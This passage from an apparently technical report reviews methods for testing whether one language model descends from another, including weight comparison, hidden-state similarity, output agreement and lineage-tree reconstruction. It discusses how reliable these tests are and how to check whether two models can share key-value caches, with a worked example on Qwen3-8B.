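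The rule works if the cosine between the child's update and the witness's is less than half the ratio of their lengths (child's divided by witness's). With a cosine of 0.1, for example, the child must have changed more than a fifth as much as the witness. This requirement may explain why the method was less accurate for derivatives made with preference training or reinforcement learning (91.4%) than for those made with supervised fine-tuning (96.2%). Using every available witness raised accuracy over both kinds of derivative from about 95% to 99.4%.

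Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights with behaviour. They construct an artificial model from the suspected parent *P*, the suspected child *C* and the weights *θ*<sub>0</sub> from which the parent's own training began:

*θ*<sub>Δ</sub> = *θ*<sub>0</sub> + *θ*<sub>P</sub> − *θ*<sub>C</sub>

This artificial model is meant to contain what fine-tuning removed or changed. If *C* descends from *P*, the answers of *C* and the artificial model should together account for *P*'s answers. A small trained network scores how well they do, using five answers to each of 300 prompts.

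In one experiment on image classifiers, the method still flagged 76% of the models that an attacker had distilled from a stolen model's descendant. These results are useful to an owner looking for copies, but they would be false alarms for someone planning to exchange caches, because a distilled model need not contain any of the original weights.

### Comparing hidden states and outputs

A tester who can run both models can compare their hidden states on the same prompts. Bin Adil and Aamir credit one such method, REEF, with the strongest published resistance to tampering, though it requires a graphics processor. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments with very small networks, a related measure called SVCCA separated 30 parent–descendant pairs from 22 other pairs without error.

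Many of these methods, including centred kernel alignment, would link a copy with reordered hidden units to the original model. That helps in a dispute about copying, but it doesn't show that the two models can use each other's hidden states.

Some tests need only the models' outputs. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena check whether two models predict the same next tokens more often than unrelated models do. This test is easy to run, but models distilled from the same teacher might also agree unusually often without sharing any weights.

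Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover a whole family tree from the probabilities that each model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of correct answers to that task, and later derivatives tend to inherit the increase. For each task, they measure the average change in log-probability, *δ*, from a possible parent *f* to a model *m*. They then calculate

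*s*(*f* → *m*) = *δ*<sub>(1)</sub> − max(*δ*<sub>(2)</sub>, |*δ*<sub>min</sub>|)

where *δ*<sub>(1)</sub> and *δ*<sub>(2)</sub> are the two largest changes and *δ*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest. Suppose a developer trained a base on mathematics and then trained the result on translation. Compared with its true parent, the final model has improved only at translation, so the score is high. Compared with the base, it has improved at both tasks, which lowers the score. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

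### How reliable the tests are

The table gives the main results. Li and colleagues ran the output test, by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, on their own collection of models.

| Test | Access needed | Models tested | Result | Known or likely weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 13 derivatives, 107 wrong pairings | All 13 parents found, no false matches | Reordered or rotated weights, added layers |
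| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | Small networks; 10 models with LLaMA-2's architecture | No errors | Models that differ in depth or width |
| Li and colleagues | Weights of three relatives | 176 models in 16 families | Right parent in 95.3% of decisions | Very small or very similar updates |
| Shang and colleagues | Weights and answers | Relatives of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97% and 99% of true pairs found; 2% and 1% false alarms | Heavy pruning |
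| Output test | Outputs | 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs | 91% of related pairs found, one false alarm | Possibly a shared teacher |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities of given answers | 25 trees of 7 or 9 models | 74% of parents found, 56% without the training examples | Unknown tasks, missing models |

Perfect scores mean less when the sample is small. Even if Bin Adil and Aamir's cases were all independent, a tool that misses 20% of derivatives or wrongly matches nearly 3% of unrelated pairs could have produced their results. Thakur and Khoury compared LLaMA-2 with seven unrelated models, and a threshold based on so few guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is no higher than one in eight.

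Li and colleagues used the lineage that uploaders declared on Hugging Face as the ground truth. Some of those declarations may be wrong, so some of the method's answers may have been scored incorrectly, in either direction. The method was much less reliable at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

Even the output test's single false alarm could matter in a large search. If only one pair in a thousand were related, the same error rates would make about three in ten reported matches false. A tester could narrow the search with the output test, then compare the weights of any public models it flags. Distances between weights were enough to identify every link in the trees built by Ogawa and colleagues, but not the direction of each link.

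### Why ancestry doesn't settle compatibility

A model can keep its base model's weights almost unchanged and still produce a cache that other models built on that base can't use. If a developer rotated the values in an attention head and reversed the rotation in the next matrix, the other matrices would still show that the models share a base, but another model built on it couldn't use the rotated values correctly.

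Reordering the neurons between attention layers makes the affected weights look unrelated to the originals but leaves the hidden states, keys and values unchanged, so the cache remains just as usable.

Ordinary training can also make ancestry an unreliable guide to compatibility. An update to Qwen3-30B-A3B lost most of its ability to look up records when it used its predecessor's cache, whereas Qwen3-4B could partly use the cache of Qwen3-8B, even though the two have no known common ancestor. A provenance test is therefore a good way to choose which pairs to try, but compatibility still has to be tested with a real cache.

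### Testing a pair

An operator with access to both models can test them as follows:

1. Compare the configuration files and tokenizers. The number of layers, the key-value heads and their size should match, and the position settings should either match or be convertible.
2. Compare the weights to test for a common base. A positive result makes success more likely, while a negative one suggests that the pair will need a translator.
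3. Save the receiver's own cache, load it again and check that the score stays the same. Any drop is a software problem, not a difference between the models.
4. Give the receiver the sender's cache of a document, but let it process the question itself. Both models should use the same text before the document. Compare the result with the receiver's scores from its own cache and from no document at all.
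5. Swap the sender and receiver and repeat steps 3 and 4, since one direction can work much better than the other.
6. Compare the answers one by one as well as the averages, and judge the result by a limit chosen in advance.

The final score should come from test questions that the operator did not use to choose which layers to send or to train a repair. Those questions should also resemble the agents' real work, because a cache that is good enough for general questions may fail at exact lookups in a long list.

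The number of questions matters because the differences are often small. If changing the cache turns a fraction *q* of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the margin of error for the change in accuracy over *n* questions is roughly

1.96 × √(*q*/*n*)

With *q* = 15%, this is about 5 percentage points for 200 questions and 2.4 for 1,000, so a 200-question test can't reliably enforce a 5-point limit.

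### A worked example with Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B are a convenient pair because both are public and Shi, Zheng and Lou have already tested one direction. The table shows which steps have published evidence and which an operator would still have to do.

| Step | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Same architecture | DeepSeek's model card |
| Tokenizer | DeepSeek uses the tokenizer settings of its own R1-0528 | DeepSeek's model card |
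| Common base | DeepSeek names Qwen3-8B-Base as the starting point | Declaration; the operator should compare the weights |
| Save and reload | — | Operator's own test |
| DeepSeek's cache in Qwen3-8B | Keeps 94% of the score on HotpotQA and 98% on Qasper | Published test |
| Qwen3-8B's cache in DeepSeek's model | — | Operator's own test |
| Individual answers | — | Operator's own test |

The two models' tokenizers may be set to mark the start of a conversation or a user's turn differently. Before transferring any cache, the operator should give both models exactly the same sequence of tokens and check that neither program adds its own markers.

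Based on the published scores, if the operator accepted a loss of up to 5%, DeepSeek's cache would pass on Qasper's questions about scientific papers but narrowly fail on HotpotQA. The operator might reasonably allow the exchange in this direction for questions about single papers and send text for everything else. Allowing it in the reverse direction would first require separate results.

### Models behind a commercial interface

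If a model is available only through a commercial interface, outsiders can't compare its weights or hidden states. They can test its outputs, but Ogawa and colleagues' method also needs the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, which many interfaces don't provide. System prompts and filters can also change the outputs, and a provider may replace the model between tests.

Outsiders also need the right base model to compare against. If two companies built on the same unreleased base, tests against public models would not identify it. Even with the right base, failing to find a match is weak evidence of independence, since the output test missed 14 of 160 true descendants.

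Compatibility is even harder to establish, because outsiders have no access to the model's cache. Even if Cursor's Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5, outsiders couldn't measure whether another Kimi derivative can use its cache. Cursor could run the test itself, or let an auditor run it, and publish the scores without releasing the weights. Readers would still have to trust that the tested model was the one customers use.
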